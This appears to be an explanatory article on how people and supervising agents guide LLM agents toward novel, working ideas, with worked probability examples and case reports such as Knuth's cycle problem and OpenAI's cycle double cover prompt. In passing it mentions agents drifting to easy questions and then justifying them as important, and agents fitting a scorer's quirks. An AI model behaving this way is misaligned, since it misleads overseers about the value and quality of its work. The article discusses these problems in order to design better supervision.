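# Guiding an LLM agent toward unexpected but effective ideas: what human and agent supervisors have achieved

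## What guidance is, and how an unexpected but effective idea is recognised

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text. An LLM agent runs such a model in a loop with tools and memory so that it can work on a task over many steps. It can search the literature, write and run code, read the result and try again. Simon Willison, a software developer, collected 211 definitions of "agent" from people on Twitter before he settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

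Researchers, mathematicians and designers now give LLM agents open problems and often intervene as the agents work, by suggesting an approach, rejecting a weak draft or insisting that the agent keep going. Guidance means any input from a person or another agent that changes what an agent explores, keeps or abandons. In an autonomous run, nobody intervenes between the task statement and the final output. The practical question is whether guidance leads a model to an idea it would not have produced alone at the same cost.

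An agent working on a long problem does object-level work, which is the task itself, such as a proof step or an experiment. It also does meta-reasoning, which is reasoning about that work, including what to try next, what to trust and when to stop. *Thinking Before Thinking* (Dahal, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that has a promising proof whose central lemma nobody has verified. The agent can try to prove the lemma, have the rest of the argument checked, or switch to another approach. Choosing among these options is meta-reasoning. A bad choice can keep the agent on a failing approach for the rest of the run, or make it discard a correct answer it already has.

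The distinction comes from the psychology of memory. In Nelson and Narens's 1990 model, which *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (2025) restates for language models, an object level searches memory for an item, while a meta level monitors how close the search has come and controls whether it continues. Cox and Raja's *Metareasoning* builds a general AI framework on monitoring and control, intended to cover groups of agents as well as single ones. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a model may carry information about the quality of its own answer (monitoring) without reliably acting on it (control). If so, an outsider who supplies only the control might help even without knowing more about the subject than the model.

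That outsider can be a person or a second agent. When one agent decides what another should do, the first is called the controller and the second the worker. A supervising agent comments on, approves or redirects other agents' work without doing it itself.

### Forms of guidance

Guidance takes at least seven forms, and either kind of guide can give each of them.

| Form | A person | An agent |
|---|---|---|
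| Stating the goal | writes the research question | writes the instruction for each worker |
| Seeding | supplies a first experiment or a new framing of the problem | picks the earlier results from which a worker starts |
| Hinting | names a technique worth trying | passes on a warning that an earlier proof used an invalid assumption |
| Criticising | marks the gap in a draft | writes a critique for the next worker to act on |
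| Choosing among outputs | keeps one candidate out of ten | submits one stored candidate as the answer |
| Holding to a direction | refuses a change of topic | turns down a worker's request to switch |
| Setting the budget | caps the number of model calls | weighs each option against the calls that remain |

A seed is an idea, direction or reframing that the agent receives before it explores, while a hint comes during the run. The line between a hint and object-level work is blurry, which causes trouble in practice. A mathematician who tells an agent to "try induction on the number of edges" has given a hint, but one who also supplies the induction step has done part of the proof and should get more of the credit for the result.

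Holding an agent to a direction is perhaps the least obvious form of guidance in the table. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (Du and Chung, 2026) adds a Supervisor to Station, an environment in which several agents do research side by side. Each agent must send the Supervisor a proposal and commit to it for a fixed period. The Supervisor approves a change of direction only in exceptional cases, such as a missing software package, and can't run experiments or publish papers itself. Du and Chung chose this design because they worried that agents without a clear measure of progress drift towards easy questions and then justify them as important.

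A budget determines how long an unpromising line of work continues. In the system that Dahal and colleagues built, the controller lists possible next steps before it receives the remaining budget, then weighs them against it. They chose this order so that a valuable option gets listed before it can be ruled out for using too much of the budget.

How much of this work people do depends on the set-up. *Evolving Roles of LLMs in Scientific Innovation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) sorts systems by role. An "assistant" works under a human who directs every goal and verifies every output. A "collaborator" makes proposals that a human filters, grounds and validates. A "scientist" runs the whole cycle with minimal human direction. The same underlying model can fill any of these roles, so readers need to know who did the directing and filtering before they can interpret a claim about what "the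 model" discovered.

### Unexpected and effective

An idea counts here only if it is both unexpected and effective. This excludes random strings of symbols, which are unexpected but worthless, and standard textbook methods, which may work perfectly but surprise nobody. Zhang and colleagues set a similar standard for scientific discoveries, which must be genuinely new and hold up under external verification. They report that collaborator systems struggle with a trade-off between novelty and grounding. Guidance that pushes for unexpected ideas may therefore produce more ideas that fail.

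Four measures are in common use, and they don't cover unexpectedness and effectiveness equally well. Expert raters can score an idea for both novelty and feasibility, as they have in studies of LLM research ideas, but they disagree, and a rating given before anyone tries the idea is a prediction. Rediscovery tests, like the one Du and Chung used, hide the findings of a published paper and count how many the agents recover. Experts have already vouched for these findings, but a finding can be unexpected for the agent only if the paper was not in its training data. These tests also give no credit for good ideas that are not in the paper.

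Benchmark scores measure how effective a method is, but not whether it is new. In ProgramBench, for instance, an agent rebuilds a program and is scored on the share of hidden test cases on which the copy behaves like the original. An agent that sees its score during the search can also end up fitting the scorer's quirks, so it is safer to rely on a held-out test, using data that gave the search no feedback.

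The last measure, Bayesian surprise, goes at unexpectedness directly.

### Bayesian surprise in AutoDiscovery

*AUTODISCOVERY* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that receives a dataset but no research question. Its agents propose a hypothesis, write code to test it on the data, read the result, and move on to another hypothesis. The system decides which line to pursue by how much the model's own belief changes. Its designers distrusted "interestingness" as a target because human scientists disagree so much about it.

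Take a single yes-or-no belief. Before the test the model gives the hypothesis a probability of 0.2, and after seeing the result, 0.9. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, comes to

0.9 ln(0.9/0.2) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.8) ≈ 1.354 − 0.208 ≈ 1.15 nats,

where a nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms. A belief that doesn't move scores zero.

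AutoDiscovery's own estimate is more roundabout, because it also tracks how firmly the model holds the belief. With GPT-4o, the system asks the model 30 times whether the hypothesis is true before showing the results, and 30 times afterwards. It turns the counts of "true" answers, k_prior and k_post, into two Beta distributions, which are curves over all probabilities from 0 to 1:

- prior: Beta(1 + k_prior, 1 + 30 − k_prior)
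- posterior: Beta(1 + k_prior + k_post, 1 + (30 − k_prior) + (30 − k_post))

Bayesian surprise is the divergence of the second curve from the first. Suppose the model answers "true" 6 times out of 30 before the test and 27 times out of 30 after it, matching the 0.2 and 0.9 above. The prior is then Beta(7, 25), with a mean of 0.22. The posterior is Beta(34, 28), with a mean of 0.55, because it also includes the answers from before the test. The divergence is about 7.6 nats, far more than 1.15, because the two curves are narrow and hardly overlap. The two kinds of figure are therefore not comparable, since this one is larger even though the mean moved less.

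For a hypothesis to count as surprising, the mean belief must also reach or cross 0.5. If the test were followed by 23 "true" answers instead of 27, the posterior mean would be 0.48 and the hypothesis would score zero.

AutoDiscovery then uses the count of surprising hypotheses to guide its search. It arranges hypotheses in a tree, with each one based on the results above it, and uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method known from game-playing programs, to divide effort between branches that have produced surprises and branches it has barely visited. Agarwal and colleagues ran it on 21 datasets from fields such as biology, economics and behavioural science, with a budget of 500 hypotheses each. They compared it with independent repeated sampling, one long chain of hypotheses, a greedy tree search and a beam search, all using the same agents and budget. AutoDiscovery found 5 to 29% more hypotheses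 that were surprising to the model, and did best on 17 of the 21 datasets. With o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, it no longer outperformed the greedy search.

A model's surprise is a useful guide only if it tracks what surprises people. Three raters with a master's degree or doctorate in a technical field judged each hypothesis in a sample from four datasets, and 67% of the hypotheses AutoDiscovery identified as surprising also surprised the raters. When the system instead steered by asking the model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising, interesting or useful, the figure fell to between 11 and 21%. The 67% deserves some caution, because the breakdown by the raters' familiarity with the subject gives 64, 66 and 62%, and no weighted average of those is 67. The raters were also recruited from an online platform and typically spent about a minute per hypothesis, so "domain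 expert" is a generous description of them.

The results provide much less evidence about effectiveness. Raters found AutoDiscovery's hypotheses about as useful as those from the other three ways of steering (0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.78 to 0.80). Its surprises were also more often patterns that the model had rated likely but the data failed to show than patterns it had rated unlikely but the data supported. Such negative results can be valuable, but they aren't ideas that work.

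Some of the surprises were also repeats. AutoDiscovery measured the model's prior belief without showing it the run's earlier findings, so a hypothesis that followed from one of them could count as a surprise again. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, showed the model the 25 most similar earlier results before asking for its prior. They now counted a surprise when the mean belief moved by at least 0.3. The number of surprises fell by 37.5%, a share they call spurious. This is a net figure, since 53.5% of the old surprises vanished and new ones equal to 16% of the old total appeared. In a small check with human experts, 13 of 44 surprises in neuroscience and 8 of 32 in social science were largely implied by what the system had already found.

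In February 2026 the AutoDiscovery team revised the method. The model now chooses among five answers from "definitely false" to "definitely true", and the reward is the shift in mean belief, which is easier to interpret than a divergence. Runs had been fully autonomous, but researchers can now seed them by supplying the first experiments. The team published no comparison of seeded and unseeded runs alongside the change.

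### Guided successes and the best-of-n baseline

AutoDiscovery compares its method with plain repeated sampling at the same budget. Most accounts of guided discovery include no such comparison. In a typical account, a researcher works with a model for an afternoon and makes a dozen or so suggestions, and near the end the model produces an unexpected idea that turns out to work. The model might have produced the idea without those suggestions, because it had many chances to do so and LLM output varies from one attempt to the next.

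A single success after 15 guided exchanges is weak evidence that the guidance had any effect, unless someone knows how rarely the idea appears without it. Suppose an idea has a 5% chance of appearing in any one unguided attempt. The chance that it appears at least once in n independent attempts is 1 − (1 − 0.05)ⁿ, which is about 54% for 15 attempts and about 90% for 45.

This is why guidance is compared with a best-of-n baseline, which is the best of n independent unguided attempts, with n set so that their total cost matches that of the guided run. If the idea has a 1% chance of appearing in each attempt, 15 attempts produce it only 14% of the time, so a guide who gets it reliably has contributed something.

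The arithmetic assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, so it overstates how well repeated sampling works when the 5% is an average over problems of varying difficulty. Suppose the model has a 10% chance per attempt on half the problems and no chance on the rest. Then 15 attempts solve about 40% of the problems, and no amount of resampling solves more than 50%. Guidance has the most room to help on the half that the model never solves alone.

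Someone also has to notice the idea among the 15 outputs. Dahal and colleagues define the success rate as coverage multiplied by selection. Coverage is the probability that a run produces at least one correct or good candidate, and selection is the probability that the run submits a good candidate given that it has produced one. The 54% above measures only coverage. If an agent picked the good output half the time, it would succeed in only 27% of cases, and a person who read all 15 and spotted the good one could double that without contributing any ideas. A fair baseline therefore gives the unguided attempts the same judge as the guided run.

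When the guide is one component of a larger system, researchers can also run an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system to see what that part contributed. In either kind of test, they have to count the guide's own effort as part of the guided run. For a controlling agent, that means including its model calls. A mathematician's time is harder to include because it has no obvious equivalent in extra samples.

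## Why guidance should help, and where it should stop helping

Repeated sampling finds a rare idea only if the attempts differ. Several recent studies suggest that language models tend to produce similar ideas, which is the main reason to think guidance could help.

### How narrow unguided ideas are

Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, first published in May, examined research ideas generated by LLMs. They sorted papers from three large machine-learning conferences into research areas by the earlier work the papers cite, and kept 19 areas with papers in every year from 2022 to 2025. In each run, one of four set-ups received the titles and abstracts of five related papers and had to propose a new idea. The simplest set-up was a single prompt. In AIScientist, an agent revises its own idea over five rounds, while ResearchAgent works through the problem,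 the method and the experiment in stages. In AgentLaboratory, a "postdoc" agent and a "PhD student" agent discuss a plan. Tang and Yang paired each set-up with six fairly small open models, and 51,360 runs produced 37,802 usable ideas.

Tang and Yang measured concentration with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers that are close together when the texts have similar meanings. They scored closeness by cosine similarity, which has a maximum of 1. AI ideas from the same area had an average similarity of 0.82 to 0.84, compared with 0.77 for human papers. Ideas from different models overlapped almost as much as ideas from the same model. The AI ideas were also closer to the five starting papers (0.92) than later human papers that cited at least two of them were (0.88). In 85% of cases, the research question was already in the starting papers, according to a cut-off that Tang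 and Yang set by hand.

All four prompts had included a request for novelty. AgentLaboratory's was even for an idea "very innovative and unlike anything seen before". Such general requests evidently have little effect.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the models, because a human author has read far more than five abstracts. An expanded version of the study covers 219,655 ideas in 12 fields, including some from OpenAI's GPT-5.4. In this version, a language model first summarises AI ideas and human papers under the same headings, which should remove many differences of style. The AI ideas were still narrower in every field except mathematics, but the gap was modest. Their average distance from the centre of their area was about 6% smaller than that of human papers, compared with about 25% in the first version. The two versions use different fields and models, so it is hard to say why the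 gap shrank.

Other studies also find that models tend to produce similar ideas. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 6,749 scientists rate AI ideas derived from the scientists' own preprints, and report that models without extended reasoning collapse into a narrow "hivemind". That term comes from *Artificial Hivemind*, in which Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers to each request from each model. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers was above 0.8. When 25 models wrote metaphors about time, their answers formed two main groups, one about a river and a smaller one about a weaver.

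Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, dispute the interpretation of these scores. Two answers to the same prompt resemble each other even when their ideas differ, and 20 to 32% of such pairs score above 0.8. The pairs that Jiang and colleagues measured scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so this resemblance explains only part of the effect. But nobody had collected human answers for comparison, and humans may also give similar answers, as people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

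Schaeffer and colleagues also found more than two groups of metaphors. In their own sample of 750 time metaphors from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river, and the rest included many rarer comparisons. Of the 37 comparisons they counted, 26 appeared only in answers that offered several metaphors at once. So the models could produce unusual ideas but rarely did when they gave a single answer.

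### A hint as a change of probability

We can think of a hint as changing the probability that an attempt uses a given approach. If that probability is p and the attempts are independent, the approach takes 1/p attempts to appear on average. A hint that raises p from 0.001 to 0.2 cuts the expected number from 1,000 to 5. Having a 95% chance of seeing the approach at least once takes 2,995 attempts without the hint and 14 with it. The hint provides log₂(0.2/0.001) ≈ 7.6 bits of information, about as much as picking one option out of 200 equally likely ones, which an expert can often do in a sentence.

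A wrong hint does the reverse. If it draws the model away from a good approach, so that p falls from 0.2 to 0.001, the expected number of attempts rises from 5 to 1,000. This asymmetry makes even a fairly reliable guide risky. Suppose the model uses the right approach in 5% of unguided attempts, so that it needs 20 on average. A right hint raises the figure to 20% and a wrong one lowers it to 0.1%. With a guide who is right nine times out of ten, the expected number of attempts is

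0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1,000 = 104.5,

which is about five times worse than no guide at all. The guide would have to be right more than 98.5% of the time to break even.

If the agent may drop the hint and return to unguided attempts after 15 failures, the average falls to about 8, because a wrong hint wastes only about 15 attempts. A guide who holds an agent to a direction should therefore also say when the agent may give it up. These figures are only illustrative. Neither Schaeffer and colleagues nor Tang and Yang gave a model a deliberately misleading hint.

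Schaeffer and colleagues tested vague instructions on the metaphor task. One version told the model to consider what most language models would write and then choose something else, and another cast it as a poet known for startling imagery. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. The effective number of ideas (the number of equally common ideas that would give the same spread) rose from 3.3 to about 4, which could be due to chance. The share of unclassifiable answers also roughly doubled, and nobody rated the quality of the results. Vague encouragement seems to make the most common idea less frequent without clearly widening the range of ideas, so a guide who wants a particular rare approach probably has to name it or something close to it.

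### Drawing out an idea or supplying information

Guidance can elicit an idea that the model can already produce, or it can supply information that the model lacks. The hint "try a probabilistic argument" usually elicits an idea, since any current model can describe such arguments. An unpublished measurement from yesterday's experiment has to come from outside the model. So a second copy of the same model might work as a guide for eliciting ideas, but it can't supply a fact that neither copy has unless it looks the fact up or runs an experiment.

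Success after a hint doesn't settle which of the two happened. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, discuss the same problem for fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on new examples. They note that a latent capability and a missing one can look identical if one compares only what the model does before training. Their proposal is to count the information that the model absorbs. Before the model learns from each example, they record how many bits it would need to encode the correct label, which is −log₂ of the probability it gave that label. They add these up and subtract what the finished model would need for the same number of new examples:

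excess description length = total bits during training − n × (average bits per new example afterwards).

If four training examples take 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.5 bits, and the finished model needs 0.5 bits per new example, the result is 4 − 4 × 0.5 = 2 bits. Teaching a model a new capability takes more information than bringing out a latent one, which may need very little data.

This measure doesn't directly apply to a hint in a prompt, because a hint changes no parameters. But Donoway and colleagues show that a single example can remove many bits of uncertainty about a rule, so a short hint doesn't prove that the model already knew the rest.

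For prompts, the most direct test is to sample the model many times without the hint. If the idea appears even once, the model could already produce it, and the hint made it more likely. If the idea never appears, the model may still be able to produce it, because after n failed attempts the true probability could be as high as about 3/n (at 95% confidence). For example, 1,000 attempts could miss an idea that turns up 0.3% of the time.

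A researcher can then remove the suspected fact from the hint but keep the general direction. If the model still succeeds, it didn't need to be told the fact. If it succeeds only when the hint includes the fact, the researcher can ask it about the fact in a separate session. If the model can't state the fact there, the guide very likely supplied it; otherwise, the hint was a reminder. Case reports seldom include any of these checks.

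### What a check is worth

Some guidance adds no ideas and only helps the agent monitor and control its reasoning. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) takes its account of meta-reasoning partly from the psychologists Ackerman and Thompson (2017). It introduces DOLORES, an agent whose prompt contains worked examples of how people break tasks into steps. Across four question-answering and research benchmarks, DOLORES beat the strongest competing set-up by 24.8% on average. This is encouraging for guides who know how to organise work but don't know the answer. However, the study compared whole systems, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the human examples, and the tasks didn't ask for unexpected ideas.

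Control also takes time and computation. Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald accounted for this by defining the value of a computation as how much it is expected to improve the final decision, minus the loss from the time and resources it uses.

Take an agent with a finished proof that is right with probability 0.6. A fresh attempt would be right with probability 0.5, and a perfect check of the existing proof costs 0.05, measured on the same scale as the chance of success. Without the check, the agent does best to submit the proof and succeeds with probability 0.6. With the check, it submits the proof if it is right and makes a fresh attempt if it is wrong:

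0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

The check is therefore worth 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.05 = 0.15. It would be worth paying for at any cost below 0.20. (If the fresh attempt costs 0.05 as well, the agent pays for it only 40% of the time, and the value falls to 0.13.)

Suppose the proof is right with probability 0.95. The check could add at most 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025, which is less than the penalty for running it, so the agent should submit, and a guide who demands verification does harm. But if the agent believes its proof is 95% likely to be right when the true figure is 60%, it will skip a check worth 0.15, and a guide with a better estimate can help by insisting on it. Real agents don't know these probabilities. The controller that Dahal and colleagues built follows a prompt to weigh its options in words and doesn't calculate these values.

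### Finding a good candidate and submitting it

The rule that a run's success rate is coverage times selection takes one line to derive. Let C be the event that a good candidate appears in the run, and S the event that the agent submits one. S can't happen without C, so

Pr(success) = Pr(S) = Pr(S and C) = Pr(C) × Pr(S given C) = coverage × selection.

Dahal and colleagues call a failed run "coverage-bound" if it never contained a correct answer, which a better judge can't fix. They call it "selection-bound" if it contained a correct answer but submitted something else, in which case more ideas may not help. The forms of guidance affect coverage and selection as follows.

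| Guidance | Effect on coverage | Effect on selection |
|---|---|---|
| Stating the goal | decides what the agent attempts | gives it a standard for judging results |
| Seeding and hinting | makes some approaches more likely and others less so | little direct effect |
| Criticising | leads to a repaired candidate | exposes the flaw in an attractive one |
| Choosing among outputs | none, if it comes at the end | direct |
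| Holding to a direction | gives a slow approach time, or prolongs a dead end | little direct effect |
| Setting the budget | allows more attempts | pays for more checks |

Because the factors multiply, a drop in one can outweigh a gain in the other. Suppose a run has a coverage of 0.4 and a selection of 0.9, so it succeeds 36% of the time. A guide then asks for wilder ideas, which raises coverage to 0.6 but lowers selection to 0.5, because the good candidate is harder to recognise among the bad ones. The success rate falls to 30%.

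This is a serious concern for unexpected ideas because there is usually no answer key to check them against. Jiang and colleagues collected 31,250 human judgements of open-ended answers, with 25 people judging each item. Language-model judges matched the human ratings less well where people disagreed with one another, even when the answers were of similar overall quality. Unusual ideas probably divide opinion more often than familiar ones, so a supervising agent may be least reliable at judging the ideas for which its judgement is most needed.

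### Shared blind spots

If the supervisor and the worker run on the same model, they may make the same mistakes. A lemma that looks obvious to the worker may look obvious to the supervisor too, and then the supervisor's approval raises confidence without adding information. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) raises the broader worry that an AI trained on the scientific literature may reproduce its consensus "even when the consensus is wrong."

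In the proof example, the perfect check was worth 0.15. Suppose the supervisor still accepts every right proof but catches only a share d of the wrong ones. The value of its check is 0.4 × d × 0.5 − 0.05, or 0.2d − 0.05, which is positive only if d is above one quarter. A check that misses 80% of the wrong proofs therefore has negative value. A fresh attempt by the same model may also repeat the original error, which would make even a good check less valuable.

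Two copies of a model can judge the same work differently if they see different things. The worker has just written the argument, while a supervisor can read it without the history that led there. Dahal and colleagues found some evidence for this in olympiad-style proofs. When workers running on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated their own proofs, they rated a correct proof above a wrong one 55% of the time, counting ties as half, which is barely better than chance. The controller, running on the same model, reached 88%. The gap was smaller with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and in one setting it nearly vanished. The controller could also consult other results from the run, so its fresh context may not explain the whole gap. Still, the same model caught errors it had missed when rating its own proofs, so sharing a model with the worker doesn't always prevent a supervisor from helping.

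Using another model is the other obvious remedy, and *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends mixing architectures, training data and adversarial critics. It is uncertain how independent the models would be. Jiang and colleagues found average similarities of 0.71 to 0.82 between the answers of different models, and warn that a group of models may not be truly diverse if their training overlaps. The criticism by Schaeffer and colleagues applies here too, since part of that similarity comes from answering the same prompt. Models that give similar answers may also still make different mistakes, so a researcher would have to measure how many of the first model's mistakes a second model catches to know whether it helps.

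Human supervisors also share blind spots, because scientists in a field learn from much the same textbooks and institutions. When two judges disagree, *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* recommends finding the assumption that divides them and choosing an experiment that can show which judge is right, rather than averaging their answers.

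## Case reports from mathematicians and scientists who guided a model

Researchers who get a surprising result from a model often publish an account of how they did it, sometimes including the wording of each prompt. The five accounts below all describe successes, and four come at least partly from the company that built the model. The human contributions ranged from reminders about keeping notes to the missing step of a proof.

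### Knuth's problem and the instruction to keep notes

In early 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth had been working for several weeks on a problem for a future volume of *The Art of Computer Programming*. His friend Filip Stappers gave it to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and had half of it solved about an hour later (Knuth, 2026, *Claude's Cycles*).

The problem concerns a grid of m × m × m points with coordinates i, j and k, which run from 0 to m − 1 and then wrap around to 0. Three one-way arrows leave each point, one for each coordinate, and each arrow raises its coordinate by 1. The task is to find a rule, for all m above 2, that divides the 3m³ arrows into three closed routes that each visit every point exactly once. Knuth had solved m = 3, and Stappers had found solutions for each m from 4 to 16, so a general rule probably existed. Blind search was hopeless even for small grids.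 A point's three arrows can be shared among the three routes in 6 ways, so the 27 points of the m = 3 grid allow 6²⁷, or about 10²¹, assignments.

Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's own words and told it to update a file called plan.md after every program it ran, before doing anything else. Knuth mentions no mathematical hint at this stage.

With the help of Claude's notes, Knuth could describe the 31 explorations that followed. Simple formulas failed, and a brute-force search was too slow. Claude then found a single route through the whole grid, but couldn't split the remaining arrows into two more. At exploration 15 it sorted the points into layers by the sum s = i + j + k (mod m), which every arrow raises by 1. This made m = 3 quick to solve by computer. Exploration 20 used simulated annealing, a randomised search that sometimes accepts a worse arrangement to avoid getting stuck.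 By exploration 25 Claude had concluded that such searches could find individual solutions but no general rule, and noted "Need pure math." Exploration 27 was a near miss, with three routes that each visited every point but clashed at 3(m − 1) of them, and exploration 29 showed that this approach could not work. Exploration 30 went back to a solution from exploration 20 and found that the choice in each layer depended on only one coordinate. Exploration 31 turned that observation into a rule for odd m, which tells each route which coordinate to raise:

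| Layer s | Further condition | Route 1 | Route 2 | Route 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | j = m − 1 | i | j | k |
| 0 | any other j | k | j | i |
| 1 to m − 2 | i = m − 1 | k | i | j |
| 1 to m − 2 | any other i | j | i | k |
| m − 1 | i = 0 | k | j | i |
| m − 1 | any other i | j | k | i |

Every row contains i, j and k once each, so no two routes use the same arrow. The hard part is proving that each route is one long loop and not several short ones, which Knuth did by hand. Route 1 changes i only where s = 0 and j = m − 1, so it must visit all m² points with one value of i before moving to the next. While i is 0, k rises by 2 between successive visits to layer 0. For m = 5, k takes the values 3, 0, 2, 4 and 1, so the route misses none. With an even m, steps of 2 would reach only half of the values, so the argument fails.

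The result is unusually well checked. Stappers ran the program for every odd m from 3 to 101, Knuth proved the result for all odd m, and Kim Morrison translated the proof into Lean, a language that lets a computer verify each step. Knuth also counted 760 rules of the same general form that work for all odd m. So Claude had many possible solutions to find, although Knuth had not found one in several weeks. Maximilian Reitbauer later found a simpler rule and worked out its proof by pasting text back and forth between GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

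Stappers mainly kept Claude working. He restarted it when it stopped on random errors, though some earlier results were lost, and reminded it to document its progress after every two or three programs. The notes may well have mattered, because Claude found the solution by returning to a result from ten explorations earlier. But Knuth reports no run without the notes or the reminders, although a few such runs would have taken only about an hour each.

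The even case suggests that persistence has limits. Stappers asked Claude to continue after its success, but it eventually got stuck and could no longer write and run its programs correctly. In another session of about four hours, it spent much of its effort on speeding up the search instead of looking for a rule. Stappers suggested CP-SAT, a solver from a Google toolkit, and Claude then found solutions for individual grids within seconds, but it still didn't find the general rule that was needed.

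Other people completed the even case with other models. Ho Boon Suan used GPT-5.3-Codex to find a complicated rule for even m ≥ 8. He then gave GPT-5.4 Pro the rule and a link to Knuth's note and asked it for a proof. He reported that he didn't have to edit the 14-page result. Keston Aquino-Michaels found a simpler rule by working with a GPT agent and a Claude agent that shared data. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), which presents a many-agent system for mathematics, mentions a much simpler rule, with computer checks up to m = 2000 and AI-written drafts of a full proof. These people changed both the model and the guidance, so their success doesn't show whether Stappers's attempts had lacked a better model or better guidance.

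### An easier problem first

A different kind of guidance appears in a collection of case studies by Bubeck, Coester and colleagues (2025), *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5*. Half of its 14 authors list OpenAI, which makes GPT-5, as an affiliation. One of them, the physicist Alexandru Lupsasca, tested GPT-5 Pro on an equation for steady waves around a rotating black hole:

∂ᵣ[Δ(r) ∂ᵣψ] + ∂ₓ[(1 − x²) ∂ₓψ] = 0, with Δ(r) = r² − 2Mr + a².

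Here ψ is the wave, r is the distance from the hole, x is the cosine of the angle from the hole's axis, M is the hole's mass and a is its angular momentum per unit of mass. Lupsasca asked for the equation's Lie point symmetries, which are continuous transformations that turn solutions into other solutions. He already knew the answer from recent work that the model could not access, in which he had found three symmetries that surprised him. They help explain why a steady tidal pull produces no response in a black hole.

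When Lupsasca asked GPT-5 Pro directly, it reasoned for about 5 minutes and wrongly answered that there were no symmetries beyond trivial ones. He opened a new session and first asked about flat space, where M and a are both zero. Δ(r) is then r², and the equation becomes a standard one from introductory physics. The model found its symmetries in about 10 minutes. He then repeated the original question in the same session, and after 18 minutes the model gave all three symmetries with the correct formulas.

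The warm-up probably drew out an ability the model already had, since the model worked out the flat-space answer itself and Lupsasca gave it no formula from his paper. He suggests that the easier problem primed the model for the harder one, which has the same symmetry structure. He also argues convincingly that the final formulas are too intricate to be a lucky guess, but another attempt without the warm-up might also have succeeded.

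Lupsasca reports only one direct attempt. The warm-up and the second attempt together took almost 29 minutes of reasoning, enough for about five direct attempts of the original length. A fair baseline would be the best of those five, and we can't tell from one trial of each kind whether the warm-up beats it.

Lupsasca also knew beforehand that "no symmetries" was wrong, and a physicist who didn't might have accepted it and stopped. Choosing the warm-up depended less on knowing the answer, because setting the mass and rotation to zero is an obvious way to simplify a black-hole equation. So the technique seems usable by someone who doesn't know the answer but has some reason to distrust the first reply.

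In his own experiment in the collection, Sébastien Bubeck seeded GPT-5 Pro with the first version of a research paper on gradient descent, a method that minimises a function by taking repeated steps downhill. The question was how large the steps can be if the improvement from one step to the next is never to grow. The first version proved that this condition holds for steps up to 1/L, where L is the limit on how quickly the function's slope can change, and that it can fail for steps above 1.75/L. Bubeck asked the model to improve the 1/L bound without further assumptions, and in less than 18 minutes it produced a proof for steps up to 1.5/L, which he verified. The paper's second version had already raised the bound to 1.75/L, so he also inspected the model's reasoning to make sure that it had not searched the web.

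Bubeck adds that OpenAI's internal models, which can reason for a few hours, derived the full 1.75/L from the question alone. A model with more time therefore didn't need the seed, but people still supplied the question, which Bubeck believes nobody had studied before the paper. He also reports that this was his first attempt at such an experiment, a detail that most success stories omit.

The immunologist Derya Unutmaz showed GPT-5 Pro data from experiments in which his laboratory had briefly blocked immune cells' use of sugar. The model predicted that the same treatment, applied while making CAR-T cells (immune cells engineered to attack cancer), would make them better at killing cancer cells. Here too, the laboratory had already confirmed the prediction in unpublished work that the model had not seen.

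Such hidden answers make good checks, but a guide who knows them may keep prompting after a wrong answer and stop after a right one. Bubeck and colleagues warn that results can depend on fine details of the prompts and follow-ups, and may be hard to reproduce.

### One prompt for 64 agents

The guidance behind OpenAI's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture, announced in July 2026, was much longer and came all at once. A graph is a set of points joined by edges, and a bridge is an edge whose removal cuts off one part of the graph from the rest. The conjecture is that every graph without a bridge has a collection of cycles that together cover each edge exactly twice (OpenAI, *A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture*). The outlines of a cube's six faces do this, because each of the 12 edges borders two faces. The same idea works for any bridgeless graph that can be drawn on paper without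 edges crossing. For other graphs, the question had been open for about 50 years.

OpenAI released the instructions separately, as *Prompt used for "A proof of the cycle double cover conjecture"*. They don't outline a proof. Most of them tell a "root" agent how to manage up to 64 others, so they are guidance about meta-reasoning, addressed to a controller. The main ones, with the failures they seem designed to prevent, are:

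| Instruction | Likely purpose |
|---|---|
| Assume that a complete proof exists | to stop the model from replying that the problem is open |
| Begin with very different approaches, and don't tell most agents which one is the favourite | to delay convergence on an attractive but incomplete argument |
| Keep a register of approaches, grouped by mathematical idea | to avoid mistaking new wording for a new idea |
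| Mark an approach as blocked if it needs a lemma as hard as the conjecture, and reopen it only for a new mechanism | to stop agents from restating the problem |
| Let agents exchange ideas only after developing them separately | to expose the strengths and gaps of each approach |
| Have some agents attack every candidate proof | to catch false proofs |
| Return only a complete proof, and spend at least 8 hours before giving up | to rule out partial results and early surrender |

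Like Claude's plan.md, the register lets an agent avoid repeating a failed approach and return to an old one when something has changed. OpenAI also uses it to redirect agents when too many have settled on the same idea. This addresses the narrowness that Tang and Yang found in unguided research ideas, and is much more specific than a general request for novelty.

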